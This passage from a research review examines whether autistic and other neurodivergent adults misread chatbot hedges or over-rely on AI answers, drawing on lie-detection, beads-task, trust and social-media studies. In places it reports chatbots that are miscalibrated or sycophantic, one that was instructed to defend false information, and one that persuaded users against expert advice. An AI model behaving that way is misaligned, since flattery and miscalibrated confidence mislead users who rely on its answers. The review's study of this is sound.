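No published study appears to have compared how autistic and non-autistic adults interpret written phrases such as "probably", "I think" and "definitely". Ziatas, Durkin and Pratt studied "know", "think" and "guess" in 1998, but they worked with children, whose understanding of such words is still developing.

Wilson and Bishop's test included 16 control questions in which a speaker expressed an answer more openly. In one, a character wondered whether they would arrive by seven, and another replied, "Mmm, yes maybe, I think we're near." The right response was "maybe yes". Wilson and Bishop didn't report whether autistic and non-autistic participants differed on these questions. They excluded only two autistic participants and five controls for extremely low scores on either these questions or the grammar test. This suggests that severe difficulty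 with open expressions of doubt was rare in both groups, but a smaller difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed. The data are public, so another researcher could look for one.

Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues (2024), in *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults*, directly compared how 28 autistic and 28 non-autistic German speakers judged uncertainty from tone of voice. Participants heard one-word answers in a synthetic voice. Asked "What do you see?", the voice answered "Bananas", sometimes with a pause, an "uh" or a rising tone. Participants rated each answer from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain).

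Both groups noticed the doubt. The autistic group gave the confident version an average rating of 4.2 and the version with all three signs of doubt 1.7, compared with 4.1 and 1.5 in the other group. Across all the doubtful versions, the autistic group's ratings were slightly higher, at 2.5 compared with 2.1. That difference (p = 0.043) is not significant after correcting for the twelve comparisons the researchers made, but each participant heard each version only once, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the effect is real, autistic listeners would be slightly more likely to miss doubt in a voice, which would put them at more risk from hesitant errors, not confident ones. In written answers, only the words can express doubt.

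Children learn to recognise different signs of certainty at different ages. According to *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems*, English-speaking children can tell "I know" from "I think" by age four, and "must" from "might" at around the same age. But *Some Pieces Are Missing* cites experiments in which children didn't interpret "some" as adults do until about seven. In Noveck's experiment, 89% of the children accepted the sentence about giraffes. A five-year-old may therefore understand "It might be elephants" but miss a doubt that the speaker only implies. Krahmer and Swerts found that children aged seven and eight were still worse than adults at recognising when a speaker was unsure.

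### How misunderstanding can run both ways

Most of this research looks for the cause of a misunderstanding in the autistic person. According to the *double empathy* view, which autistic scholars did much to develop, autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, much as people from different cultures do.

De Marchena and colleagues review more than a decade of evidence that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other. Non-autistic people struggle to work out what autistic people are thinking, and conversations between two autistic people tend to have better rapport than mixed ones. More eye contact is associated with better rapport between non-autistic people but worse rapport between autistic people. Many autistic people consider it polite to ask questions to check that they have understood, while non-autistic people may take the same questions as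 rude or as a challenge to their authority.

On this view, the writer and reader share responsibility for a misread "perhaps". If the writer uses it to be polite and the reader takes it as real doubt, the two are following different conventions, and the writer could prevent the misunderstanding by choosing plainer words. Likewise, a chatbot's developers can change how it words its answers. However, the evidence for double empathy comes from conversations between people and mostly concerns rapport and impressions. It doesn't show that autistic people misjudge a chatbot's certainty, or that they would do better with a chatbot trained on autistic people's writing.

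The habit of asking questions might even protect people from a chatbot's errors. A user can type "Are you sure?" or "Where does that come from?" without offending anyone. But asking may not help if the reply is as overconfident as the first answer.

### How communities teach people to discount

If literal reading means failing to discount, it matters where discounting comes from. The best evidence on this is Rathi and colleagues' finding that bilingual people discounted an AI's hedges more in Japanese than in English.

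The same people saw both languages, so a fixed trait such as being literal or trusting cannot explain the difference. Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese hedges carry less information because speakers use them so routinely. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak ones like "I think", whereas in English 96% were moderate or strong.

The German results fit the same pattern. According to earlier research, German speakers use emphatic phrases more than English speakers do, and bilingual participants relied on such phrases less in German than in English. In both languages, people seem to have learned to discount the phrases their community overuses.

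That explanation is an inference, since the researchers didn't observe anyone learning to discount hedges. It is also incomplete, because participants relied more on all the Japanese expressions of certainty, including the emphatic ones.

Still, the results suggest that literal reading can come from inexperience as well as temperament. Someone who learned English from a textbook may know what "I think" means but not that an English colleague often says it out of courtesy, and so may take the colleague literally. Rathi and colleagues recruited only people who rated their own command of both languages as advanced, so their results don't show how less fluent readers respond. Everyone is in a similar position with a new chatbot, because nobody has had time to learn how often it is right when it says "probably".

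### Two readers and three sentences

An example with invented numbers shows what a literal reader could lose. Suppose a chatbot words its answers in three ways. Its "It is X" answers are right 80% of the time, and its "It is probably X" answers are right 70% of the time. It also writes "I may be wrong, but X" out of habit, regardless of how reliable the answer is, and those answers are also right 80% of the time.

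A literal reader gives each sentence the confidence its wording usually conveys, which we can set at 98% for "It is X", 70% for "It is probably X" and 50% for "I may be wrong, but X". A discounting reader has used the chatbot for months and knows how often each kind of sentence is correct.

Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals the truth, while relying on a wrong answer wastes L minutes. A reader who thinks the answer has a probability p of being right expects to lose (1 − p) × L minutes by relying on it. Relying on it makes sense when that is less than the one minute checking takes, which means p > 1 − 1/L. For an important question, where a mistake wastes 10 minutes, the reader should be more than 90% sure. For a minor one, where it wastes 2.5 minutes, the threshold is 60%.

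| Wording | How often it is right | Literal reader's estimate | Discounting reader's estimate | Important question | Minor question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is X" | 80% | 98% | 80% | Literal reader relies, discounting reader checks | Both rely |
| "It is probably X" | 70% | 70% | 70% | Both check | Both rely |
| "I may be wrong, but X" | 80% | 50% | 80% | Both check | Literal reader checks, discounting reader relies |

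The literal reader relies too much on "It is X". On an important question, relying on it loses the reader two minutes on average, whereas checking takes one. Both readers interpret "It is probably X" as intended and do equally well with it. The literal reader relies too little on "I may be wrong, but X", taking a minute to check a minor answer when relying on it would have lost only half a minute on average. A needless hedge can therefore also waste a literal reader's time, although in this example it wastes less than false confidence does.

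Now suppose the developers fix the wording, so that the chatbot writes "It is X" only when it is 98% likely to be right and "I may be wrong, but X" only when it is 50% likely to be. The literal reader now makes the best choice every time. The discounting reader does worse until they learn the new rates, because they waste time checking important answers that are almost certainly right and rely on minor ones that are right only half the time.

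The example makes the discounting reader unrealistically good at discounting. Real users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so many of them may be closer to the literal reader, at least for plain answers. The two groups would then differ less than they do in the table.

People who read literally should be more sensitive to wording. This helps them when the wording is accurate and harms them only when it is miscalibrated.

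## High trust as a separate cause of over-reliance

If some groups believe what they are told more readily than others, they could over-rely on AI even if they don't take statements literally. The largest recent study of whether autistic adults believe more readily used human liars, not chatbots.

### Judging liars and truth-tellers

Dando, Buchanan and Maras (2026), in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, asked 201 autistic and 193 non-autistic adults from the UK and the US to judge whether a speaker was lying. Each participant watched one filmed interview of about three and a half minutes, couldn't ask anything and got no feedback. The speakers were women who had seen a staged argument that ended with a smashed laptop. The researchers had told some to describe it truthfully and others to lie about it, with an extra £50 for following the instruction.

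The lies contained rather little detail. The two liars spoke for about half as long as the two truth-tellers and gave 11 or 12 pieces of information, compared with 24 or 27 for the truth-tellers. Each liar also said at least eleven times that she didn't know, couldn't remember or hadn't seen something, while each truth-teller said so once.

| Speaker | Autistic participants who judged her truthful | Non-autistic participants who judged her truthful |
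|---|---|---|
| Lying | 74.0% (74 of 100) | 55.6% (55 of 99) |
| Telling the truth | 68.3% (69 of 101) | 70.2% (66 of 94) |

Dando and colleagues write that autistic participants were 2.28 times more likely to believe a liar. That figure is an *odds ratio*, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. The odds of believing a liar are the number of people who believed her divided by the number who didn't, or 74/26 = 2.85 for the autistic group and 55/44 = 1.25 for the other group. But most people who read "times more likely" will compare the percentages who believed her, and 74.0% is only 1.33 times 55.6%. Odds ratios look larger than ratios of percentages when the outcome is common, as it was here.

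Autistic participants were therefore about a third more likely to believe a liar, a difference of 18 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 31 points, so the real difference could be small or very large. Two other figures in the paper are also odds ratios: "1.47 times" more likely to judge an account true (71% compared with 63%, not a significant difference) and "1.51 times" more likely to judge wrongly (53% compared with about 43%).

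The autistic participants believed liars and truth-tellers at similar rates, while the non-autistic participants believed liars about 15 percentage points less often than truth-tellers. If the autistic participants were more trusting in general, they should also have believed truth-tellers more often than the non-autistic participants did, but they didn't. The result looks more like difficulty telling lies from truth. The non-autistic participants weren't good at this either, with about 57% of their judgements correct.

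Both groups noticed that the lies had less detail. On a ten-point scale of detail, autistic participants rated the false accounts 4.4 on average and the true ones 6.4, and the other group's ratings were almost the same. But the missing detail didn't make the autistic participants more suspicious. The autistic adolescents in the strawberry experiment likewise didn't use what they knew about the farmer.

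In their ratings, autistic participants said they relied mainly on the speaker's words, while the others gave words and behaviour about equal weight. This contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which most autistic participants relied more on physical behaviour. In their written answers, 82% of the autistic participants mentioned a clash between the speaker's words and her body language. Many also used unreliable rules for spotting lies, such as that avoiding eye contact suggests deceit. Dando and colleagues suggest that some autistic people learn explicit social rules as children and apply them too widely, and that participants who saw mixed signals fell back on assuming honesty. They describe both ideas as speculative.

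Autistic participants were also more confident in their judgements (6.6 out of 10, compared with 5.3), although people were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. If autistic users were similarly confident about a chatbot's answers, they would see less reason to check them.

### From liars on video to chatbots

The study has several weaknesses even as a test of lie detection. Participants reported their own diagnoses, which nobody verified. Only two women told the lies, and other liars might have been easier or harder to catch. Recruitment also differed between the groups, with 85% of the autistic participants and 62% of the others coming from the same online panel.

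A general difference between the groups, such as in verbal ability or how carefully they worked through an online survey, might also explain some of the missed lies. Participants took a short reasoning test, half of it about what people think and feel and the other half, for comparison, about physical events. Autistic participants scored lower on the social half, as expected (2.1 out of 6, compared with 4.5), but they also scored lower on the physical half (2.5 compared with 4.4). The researchers didn't match the groups on cognitive ability.

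There is little earlier research to compare it with. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a review of deception in autism by Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues (2024), found only one study of how well autistic adults detect lies. The autistic participants were less accurate than the comparison group but no more inclined to judge people truthful. The review also cites a game in which autistic players caught fewer lies at first but improved over repeated rounds. If the same holds for AI, autistic users could learn from a chatbot's record, provided they find out when it was wrong.

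Unlike these lies on video, a chatbot's written answer has no body language to clash with the words, which removes one suspected source of the autistic group's difficulty. A chatbot's wrong answers are also usually as detailed and fluent as its right ones, so readers can't spot them by a lack of detail. The non-autistic participants may therefore have had an advantage that wouldn't help them against a confident AI error. Both differences suggest that the gap between the groups would be smaller with chatbots, although nobody has tested this.

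Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dando and colleagues cite UK research from 2025 in which 20% of neurodivergent respondents had been victims of fraud, compared with 13% of other respondents. The gap is consistent with greater vulnerability to deception, but fraudsters may also approach neurodivergent people more often, and "neurodivergent" covers several conditions.

*Conspiracy mentality in autistic and non-autistic individuals* (Roels, Begeer and colleagues, 2024) compared 682 autistic adults with 4,358 people from the general population and found no difference in the general tendency to believe conspiracy theories. This counts against the idea that autistic people believe whatever they are told. But people who believe conspiracy theories often distrust official sources, so the result is weak evidence about trust in a helpful-sounding assistant.

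### How much evidence autistic adults ask for

Another group of studies suggests that autistic people are more cautious than others. Bennert, Brosnan and colleagues (2024), in *Paranoia and Data-Gathering Biases in Autism*, gave 39 autistic and 64 non-autistic adults a standard test of how much evidence people want before they decide. One jar holds 60 black beads and 40 white ones, and the other holds the reverse. Participants see beads drawn at random from one of the jars, with each bead put back before the next draw. They can ask for up to 20 beads before saying which jar the beads came from.

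If both jars are equally likely at the start, each black bead multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly black jar by 60/40, or 1.5, and each white bead divides them by 1.5. Two black beads give odds of 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. To be more than 90% sure, you need six more black beads than white (1.5⁶ is about 11.4 to 1, or 92%). Psychologists call deciding after only one or two beads *jumping to conclusions*.

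Autistic participants asked for an average of 9.5 beads and the others for 6.6. Only 13% of the autistic group jumped to conclusions, compared with 36% of the other group. A second version replaced the beads with words such as "generous" and "annoying", and participants had to work out whether the words described a mostly liked or a mostly disliked person. Autistic participants asked for an average of 9.7 words and the others for 6.2, and 13% of the autistic group jumped to conclusions, compared with 42% of the other group. The two groups were about equally confident when they decided. Autistic participants also scored higher on a questionnaire about suspecting others of meaning harm, which does not suggest that they trust readily.

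Earlier results from the beads task are mixed. Bennert and colleagues cite a study of adolescents that also found more caution in the autistic group, and one by Jänsch and Hare that found the reverse. In that study, autistic adults asked for fewer beads than the comparison group, and a third of them jumped to conclusions, while nobody in the comparison group did. Jänsch and Hare had matched their groups on cognitive ability, which Bennert and colleagues hadn't measured, although they did adjust for education.

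Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, tested a broader theory that autistic people rely less on intuition and more on deliberate reasoning. They matched 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults on age, gender and non-verbal reasoning. The autistic participants rated themselves as less intuitive, averaging 57 compared with 73 for the other group, on a scale from 20 to 100 that measured agreement with statements like "I believe in trusting my hunches".

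Their performance didn't support this. Participants answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The autistic group gave more of the tempting wrong answers than the other group (a median of four compared with two) and fewer right ones (two compared with four), though the difference in right answers was not quite statistically significant. The groups responded similarly to short scenarios that asked which of two characters or objects was better.

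Accepting "10 cents" is a bit like accepting a plausible answer from a chatbot, because in both cases the answer comes easily and nothing prompts you to check it. These results therefore give no reason to think that autistic people are better protected from accepting wrong answers. But the study had 24 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only large differences.

Bastan and colleagues also cite four large studies in which links between autism and performance on reasoning tests disappeared after researchers adjusted for cognitive ability. Morsanyi and Hamilton (2023), in *The Development of Intuitive and Analytic Thinking in Autism*, describe the same pattern in research on figurative language, where careful matching on intelligence or verbal ability can shrink or remove the difference between autistic and non-autistic people. Researchers have not yet checked whether the lie-detection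 result holds after controlling for these abilities.

### How autistic people could be both more cautious and easier to deceive

In the beads test, people can ask for more evidence, while in the interview study they had to decide with what they had. When no more evidence is available, someone who likes to gather it before deciding may fall back on the common assumption that people are honest. Chatbot users can usually get more evidence, as in the beads test, by running a search or opening another source. If this explanation is right, autistic users might check more than other people when checking is easy, but accept more wrong answers when they are in a hurry or have nowhere else to look.

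Gathering more evidence helps only if the evidence is independent. In the beads task, each new bead adds information, but a second answer from the same chatbot may just repeat the first mistake. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, watched 77 people work with a chatbot instructed to give false information and defend it. In one pattern, people hesitated for a long time and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its wrong answer anyway. Only nine participants showed this pattern, but it shows how a person can be cautious and still over-rely.

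The two tasks also call for different skills. Judging beads takes a sense of probability, and catching a liar takes some idea of what she is trying to do. Learning how often a chatbot is wrong is more like judging beads.

Another explanation is that some of the results are wrong. The samples are small or poorly matched, and the beads studies have conflicting results. Any prediction about autistic people's reliance on AI based on these studies is a guess.

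### Trust and checking among AI users in general

More is known about the general population. In the experiment with six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half of the time, Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages people opened. People were not detectably more or less likely to open another source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Checking depended mostly on the person. After accounting for trust and the other measured factors, the usual formula for this type of statistical model implies that differences between people explained about 90% of the remaining variation in checking ordinary websites.

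Of the characteristics the researchers measured, trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. More trusting participants were less likely to open other websites or AI tools and more likely to send the same chatbot further messages, which is the least helpful way to check its answers.

Trust one standard deviation above the average roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer from the chatbot and raised the odds of accepting a right one by about 70%. Across all six questions, the gains and losses cancelled out, and trusting participants did about as well as distrustful ones. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time instead of half the time, the trusting participants would probably have done better overall than the distrustful ones, even while accepting more of its mistakes.

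Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after answering the questions, so the experiment may have influenced how much trust they reported. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three errors might well report less trust. The link between trust and acceptance is therefore probably somewhat weaker than it looks.

People who checked more ordinary websites were no more accurate, but those who tended to consult a second AI tool were. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which websites contradict each other, like the one about elephants and dolphins. A quick search would presumably help more on easier questions, so never checking would do more harm there.

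Conversation logs give some support to the idea that checking is a habit. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied about 369,000 user replies to claims or recommendations that the users could have checked. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 29% of these replies, but they did so more than 70% of the time in the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations. The answer's wording, such as its hedges and references to research, predicted the next reply only slightly better than chance (0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

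However, the logs identify conversations, not people, and some of the difference comes from the topic. Sceptical conversations were nearly three times as common in technical help as in writing tasks. The researchers also couldn't see whether people checked answers elsewhere without telling the chatbot. People can respond to hedges this way, so the weak effect of wording doesn't contradict the experiments in which hedges greatly reduced reliance.

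### Conflicting evidence on other predictors

Results conflict on whether knowing about AI protects people. In the six-question experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with seven AI terms. People who claimed more familiarity didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

The same researchers got a different result in a larger experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should set aside the money that experts recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again. Of those who had first sided with the experts, 54% to 60% changed their minds, depending on the version of the assistant. People who said they knew more about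 AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to take its side.

One experiment asked six questions with right answers, so knowing how chatbots fail could help someone choose between conflicting sources. The other used a flood-barrier decision with no right answer, so following the AI was reliance but not necessarily over-reliance. Both experiments had people rate their own knowledge, and such ratings partly reflect self-confidence. Yazan and colleagues cite research that tested knowledge objectively and found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it.

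The flood-barrier experiment also shows why a trusting personality is a poor proxy for reliance. Agreeable people, who tend to be cooperative and considerate, reported more trust in the assistant but were less likely to follow it. A person who trusts readily still has to choose when two sources disagree, and agreeable people may have been reluctant to abandon the experts.

*Need for cognition* is a person's enjoyment of effortful thinking. We might expect people who enjoy thinking hard to check more, and the behaviour Liu and colleagues recorded is consistent with that. People who relied less on the false information often read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot, and edited what they pasted. Those who relied more on it copied whole paragraphs, often five or six times a minute. But the researchers inferred how people were thinking from their clicks and keystrokes, and didn't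 measure need for cognition. Neither did Yazan and colleagues, who suggest that future studies test it.

Even if need for cognition turns out to matter, it may not differ between autistic and non-autistic people. Bastan and colleagues used a questionnaire that includes a scale based on it, and their autistic and non-autistic participants scored about the same on that scale.

The evidence that a chatbot's warmth increases over-reliance is mixed. In the six-question experiment, half of the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. They agreed with wrong answers significantly more often than people who used the neutral version (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters when the chatbot is wrong. But the estimated effect was almost as large for right answers and only just missed significance (p = 0.057), so warmth may have made people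 agree more in general. In the flood-barrier experiment, warmth had no detectable effect on people's decisions.

Age is also a poor guide to who trusts a system more. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 adults in the United States a simulated chatbot's answers to 20 prepared questions. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system less than older groups did and rated its answers as less accurate. Earlier studies had found that younger people trust voice assistants more than older people do, but trust self-driving cars and customer service chatbots less, so which age group trusts more seems to depend on the technology. Cohn and colleagues collected ratings, not decisions, so their results don't show who would act on a wrong answer.

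| Characteristic | What the studies found | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | Less checking and more agreement with right and wrong answers alike | People reported their trust after the task |
| AI literacy | Better answers when the chatbot was wrong, but more reliance in a dispute with experts | People rated their own knowledge |
| Need for cognition | No direct result in these experiments | Researchers inferred careful thinking from behaviour |
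| Warmth of the chatbot | More agreement with wrong answers in one experiment, no detectable effect in another | It may raise agreement with all answers |
| Age | Less trust among the youngest adults in one large study, mixed results earlier | Ratings may not match behaviour |

### Whether neurotype adds anything

No published study appears to have measured neurotype, trust in chatbots and reliance on wrong answers in the same people. On the evidence so far, though, if you already knew how much someone trusts chatbots and how often they check the answers, knowing that they are autistic would probably help little in predicting whether they over-rely. Trust and checking bear directly on how people use an AI's answers. The evidence about autism is less direct, since it comes from experiments with beads, puzzles and videos of people lying, and the results are mixed.

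This judgement is about prediction, not cause. Suppose autistic people did trust chatbots more, and the extra trust led them to accept more wrong answers. A trust questionnaire would already capture the difference, so knowing someone's neurotype would not improve the prediction, even though being autistic was part of the reason for the trust. Autistic people would still accept more wrong answers on average. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to compare the groups before adjusting for trust.

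Neurotype could also affect reliance in ways that a trust questionnaire doesn't measure. An autistic person might notice a warning sign and not act on it, as Dando and colleagues' participants may have done with the missing detail. Or they might wait for more evidence than a non-autistic person with the same level of trust, as Bennert and colleagues' results suggest. The first tendency would increase reliance and the second would reduce it, and either could be strong in some situations and absent in others.

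Even if the lie-detection result carried over fully to chatbots, neurotype would be a poor way to identify the people at risk. Suppose 1,000 adults each heard one lie and 20 of them were autistic, in line with the estimated 1 to 2% of the population. At the experiment's rates, about 15 of the 20 autistic people and 545 of the other 980 would believe the lie. Autistic people would make up less than 3% of those deceived.

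Settling the question would take a larger study than most in this field. If each person judged only one answer, researchers would need about 100 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an 18-point gap in percentages, and more than 400 per group to detect a 9-point gap. They would also need to match the groups on verbal ability and let only some participants look things up. These studies all compare autistic people with non-autistic people, so they don't show whether people with ADHD or dyslexia trust AI more readily than anyone else.

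## What studies of neurodivergent people using AI show

Studies of neurodivergent people who use chatbots are mainly small trials and collections of social media posts. They describe what people like about AI and what worries them. They didn't measure how often anyone acted on a wrong answer, and they had no comparison group of people who aren't neurodivergent.

### Why autistic workers preferred a chatbot's advice

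In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic adults ask two chatbots their own questions about communication at work. One was GPT-4, and the other was secretly a graduate student typing the replies. Participants chatted twice with each, for up to ten minutes each time, and rated every chat from 1 to 7.

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. They rated it higher for helpfulness (an average of 5.75, against 4.2 for the student) and dependability (5.55 against 4.4). Nine liked the layout of its answers, which were often numbered or bulleted lists. Andrew Begel, who led the research, told Carnegie Mellon University that participants wanted "quick and easy-to-digest answers". The university's article describes GPT-4's answers as black and white. The student often asked what the user wanted to do and why, and seven participants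 found these extra questions off-putting.

GPT-4 wasn't much faster than the student. A researcher checked its answers before the first six participants saw them, so they waited an average of 165 seconds for GPT-4 and 189 seconds for the student. For the other five, the researchers held GPT-4's answers back until the delay was at least as long as the student's. GPT-4 probably seemed quick because it answered without first asking for more information.

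If autistic people are drawn to clear-cut answers, they may be more likely to accept an answer that sounds clearer than the evidence allows. But people in general give lower ratings to answers that express doubt, as Zhou and colleagues found in the ratings used to train a reward model. The trial had no non-autistic participants, so it can't show that the preference for GPT-4's answers is related to autism. Those answers also differed from the student's in length, layout and politeness, and the researchers didn't vary how certain the answers sounded.

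The participant quoted in the paper's title was comparing the chatbot with her workplace rather than claiming that its answers were always right. She went on to explain that "not every company or business is inclusive". Seven participants, including her, said GPT-4 could become their main source of advice. Two would use it occasionally, one of them for a second opinion, and two were reluctant to use it for many of their problems. Four participants noticed that GPT-4 made assumptions about their situation, which made them less confident that its advice applied to them.

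A counsellor and job coach who works with neurodivergent people later reviewed the conversations. She thought some of GPT-4's advice was perfect but some was misleading, partly because it assumed difficult conversations would go well. Someone who followed its advice on asking a supervisor for adjustments might not know what to do if the supervisor refused. Other advice, such as "be approachable", was too vague to follow.

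This was one professional's opinion, and the researchers didn't find out whether anyone had acted on the advice. Jang and colleagues also see the disagreement as partly about values, because a coach may want to help a client fit in at work while the client wants to be understood. Bad advice of this kind is harder to identify than a factual error.

Nine out of 11 is 82%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 98%. That interval also assumes a random sample, whereas the researchers recruited through email lists and direct contact, and nine of the participants were women. The participants compared GPT-4 with only one person, a graduate student they believed to be another chatbot. Later papers sometimes leave out these limits. *NeuroBridge* (2025), which describes a tool for helping non-autistic people understand autistic communication, summarises the result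 as autistic individuals preferring language models to human colleagues.

### Trust and scepticism on social media

Social media posts cover many more people. In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024) searched 61 neurodivergent communities on Reddit. Only 27 of these, on autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, had enough posts about AI. The researchers read and labelled 1,653 posts, comments and replies from November 2022 to January 2024.

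False information was the most common concern in the autism, ADHD and dyslexia forums. The paper reports that it made up 55%, 80% and 75% of the concerns raised, respectively, but those percentages imply that the number of concerns was very small.

| Forums | Most discussed use of AI | Entries that raised a concern | Those about false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | Communicating with other people | 11 | 6 |
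| ADHD | Work and productivity | 15 | 12 |
| Dyslexia | Learning | 8 | 6 |
| Social anxiety | Emotional well-being | 5 | 1 |

These figures can't show that people with ADHD worry more about false information than autistic people do. They also can't show that most users don't worry about it, because nobody asked them, and someone who posts a tip for writing emails has no particular reason to mention accuracy.

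The posts do show that some neurodivergent users know about the problem and warn others. One autistic user told people not to learn about autism from AI without checking the facts, noting that it draws on an internet full of misinformation. A user with ADHD argued that ChatGPT reflects how the majority thinks and so can't capture how people like them think.

Other posts show a great deal of trust in AI. After hours of conversation, one person with social anxiety came to believe that the AI genuinely cared about its users. An autistic user relied on ChatGPT to explain why people behave as they do. A wrong explanation of a colleague's behaviour could go unnoticed for a long time, because the user can't look up the colleague's motives.

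Carik and colleagues also list "overreliance" among the concerns, but the posts they quote about it are mostly about company and social skills. One autistic user feared giving up real friends because ChatGPT was easier, and planned to set limits. A person could depend on a chatbot for company and still check everything it says about medicine or tax.

Ma and colleagues collected their 3,984 posts, dated January 2023 to September 2025, from Reddit, X and Tumblr. They began with 6,013 posts that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, then used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to remove those that weren't about people's own experiences. They labelled 239 perceived benefits and 50 perceived risks, one of which was that ChatGPT reinforces mistaken beliefs.

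Users disagreed most sharply about self-diagnosis. One had ChatGPT write a detailed questionnaire based on the official criteria for autism, and said it had confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. This user relied heavily on a confident answer, although the answer may have been right. Another user called this one of the worst ways to diagnose autism, because "ChatGPT is coded to agree with you".

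Ma and colleagues use the second user's warning as part of their main evidence for the risk to people who read literally. They also quote someone who had persuaded ChatGPT to call itself "autism-adjacent", apparently as a joke. Both users had noticed that ChatGPT is too agreeable. The researchers go further and describe autistic users' "inability to distinguish between emotional validation and factual confirmation". Some users may have that difficulty, but the quoted posts are better evidence that others can tell the difference.

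The risk they describe also depends more on the AI agreeing with the user than on how confidently it does so. If a user suggests a mistaken explanation for a symptom, "you may well be right" could reinforce it almost as much as "you're right". This can happen to anyone, whether or not they take statements literally. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper about how people choose between AI advisers, cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

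*I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) found similar worries on Reddit's general ChatGPT forum, where people who discussed their mental health with ChatGPT were concerned about inaccurate information and overly affirmative replies. Some mentioned being autistic or having ADHD or dyslexia, but the forum is open to everyone, so these concerns aren't limited to neurodivergent users. We can't tell from the posts which group worries more.

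People who post warnings on social media may not check answers themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also cites evidence that people sometimes take an AI's advice despite having reservations about it. Someone who praises ChatGPT online, meanwhile, may check its answers carefully at work. Ma and colleagues could not confirm that the writers were autistic or had written the posts without AI. Their data also leave out people who don't write online, including many with limited language or high support needs.

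### A participant who feared trusting too much

One small trial recorded a worry about over-reliance that is relevant to the claim. Haroon and Dogar (2024), in *TwIPS*, tested a messaging app with eight autistic adults, four of whom had a formal diagnosis. The app used GPT-4 to explain the tone, sarcasm, figures of speech and emojis in incoming messages. It also predicted how the recipient would react to a draft and suggested a gentler version if the draft seemed blunt.

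Participants strongly agreed that the app interpreted messages correctly, with an average rating of 6.5 out of 7. But they were chatting with an imaginary character called Ben, so they couldn't check the app's interpretations against what a real sender meant. In the second half of the trial, GPT-4 also wrote Ben's messages, which may have made them unusually easy for the app to explain. The rating shows that participants found the explanations convincing, and the explanations may also have been right.

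One participant feared that she would come to expect too much of the app, and said, "I'm going to trust it when I shouldn't trust it." She asked for a visual "certainty measure" to show how confident the app was in each interpretation, which she thought would remind people that the computer could be wrong. Haroon and Dogar suggest either such a visual sign or words like "could" and "might" in place of "will" and "must".

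Her request is evidence that some autistic people do notice the problem, although she was only one of eight. It also fits the prediction that literal readers benefit from accurate statements of doubt. However, the researchers didn't test a certainty measure or assess how literally she read.

Participants readily overruled the app when it commented on their own messages. When it warned one person that a message might sound dismissive of large groups, she replied that this was "exactly the point". Another had meant to sound unenthusiastic. They knew what they wanted to say, so they could check the app's advice against that. They had much less to check it against when the message came from someone else. The same person might therefore be sceptical of AI on one question and rely on it for another, depending on what they already know.

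### ADHD, dyslexia and intellectual disability

There is less evidence about other neurodivergent groups, and much of it concerns whether AI is useful. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) mentions LaMPost, an email-writing assistant that dyslexic users found interesting despite the limits of the models available in 2022. It also mentions research on AI in ADHD treatment that raised concerns about privacy and culture.

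The Reddit posts suggest another reason people might accept more wrong answers. Some users with ADHD asked ChatGPT to summarise long documents because they lost concentration when reading them. Someone who needs a summary for that reason is unlikely to read the whole document to check it. A dyslexic user who reads slowly pointed out that people still have to read ChatGPT's answers, and checking them usually means reading even more.

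In the earlier example of two readers, checking an answer took one minute and a mistake wasted 10, so relying on an answer without checking made sense only if the reader was more than 90% sure of it. This threshold is 1 − c/L, where c is the minutes needed to check and L is the minutes a mistake wastes, so it falls to 70% for someone who needs three minutes to check. The slower reader can sensibly accept answers that the faster one would check, and will therefore accept more wrong ones, without being any more literal or trusting. No study of dyslexic chatbot users appears to have tested this, but the calculation gives a reason to make checking easier, for instance by reading sources aloud.

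The closest evidence on intellectual disability concerns trust in other people. For *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers*, Curry, Singh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 relatives and support professionals who help autistic people and people with intellectual and developmental disabilities at work. In one example, which is much like acting on a confident AI error, a worker accepts a colleague's permission to use a company car and then receives an official warning because the colleague had no authority to give it.

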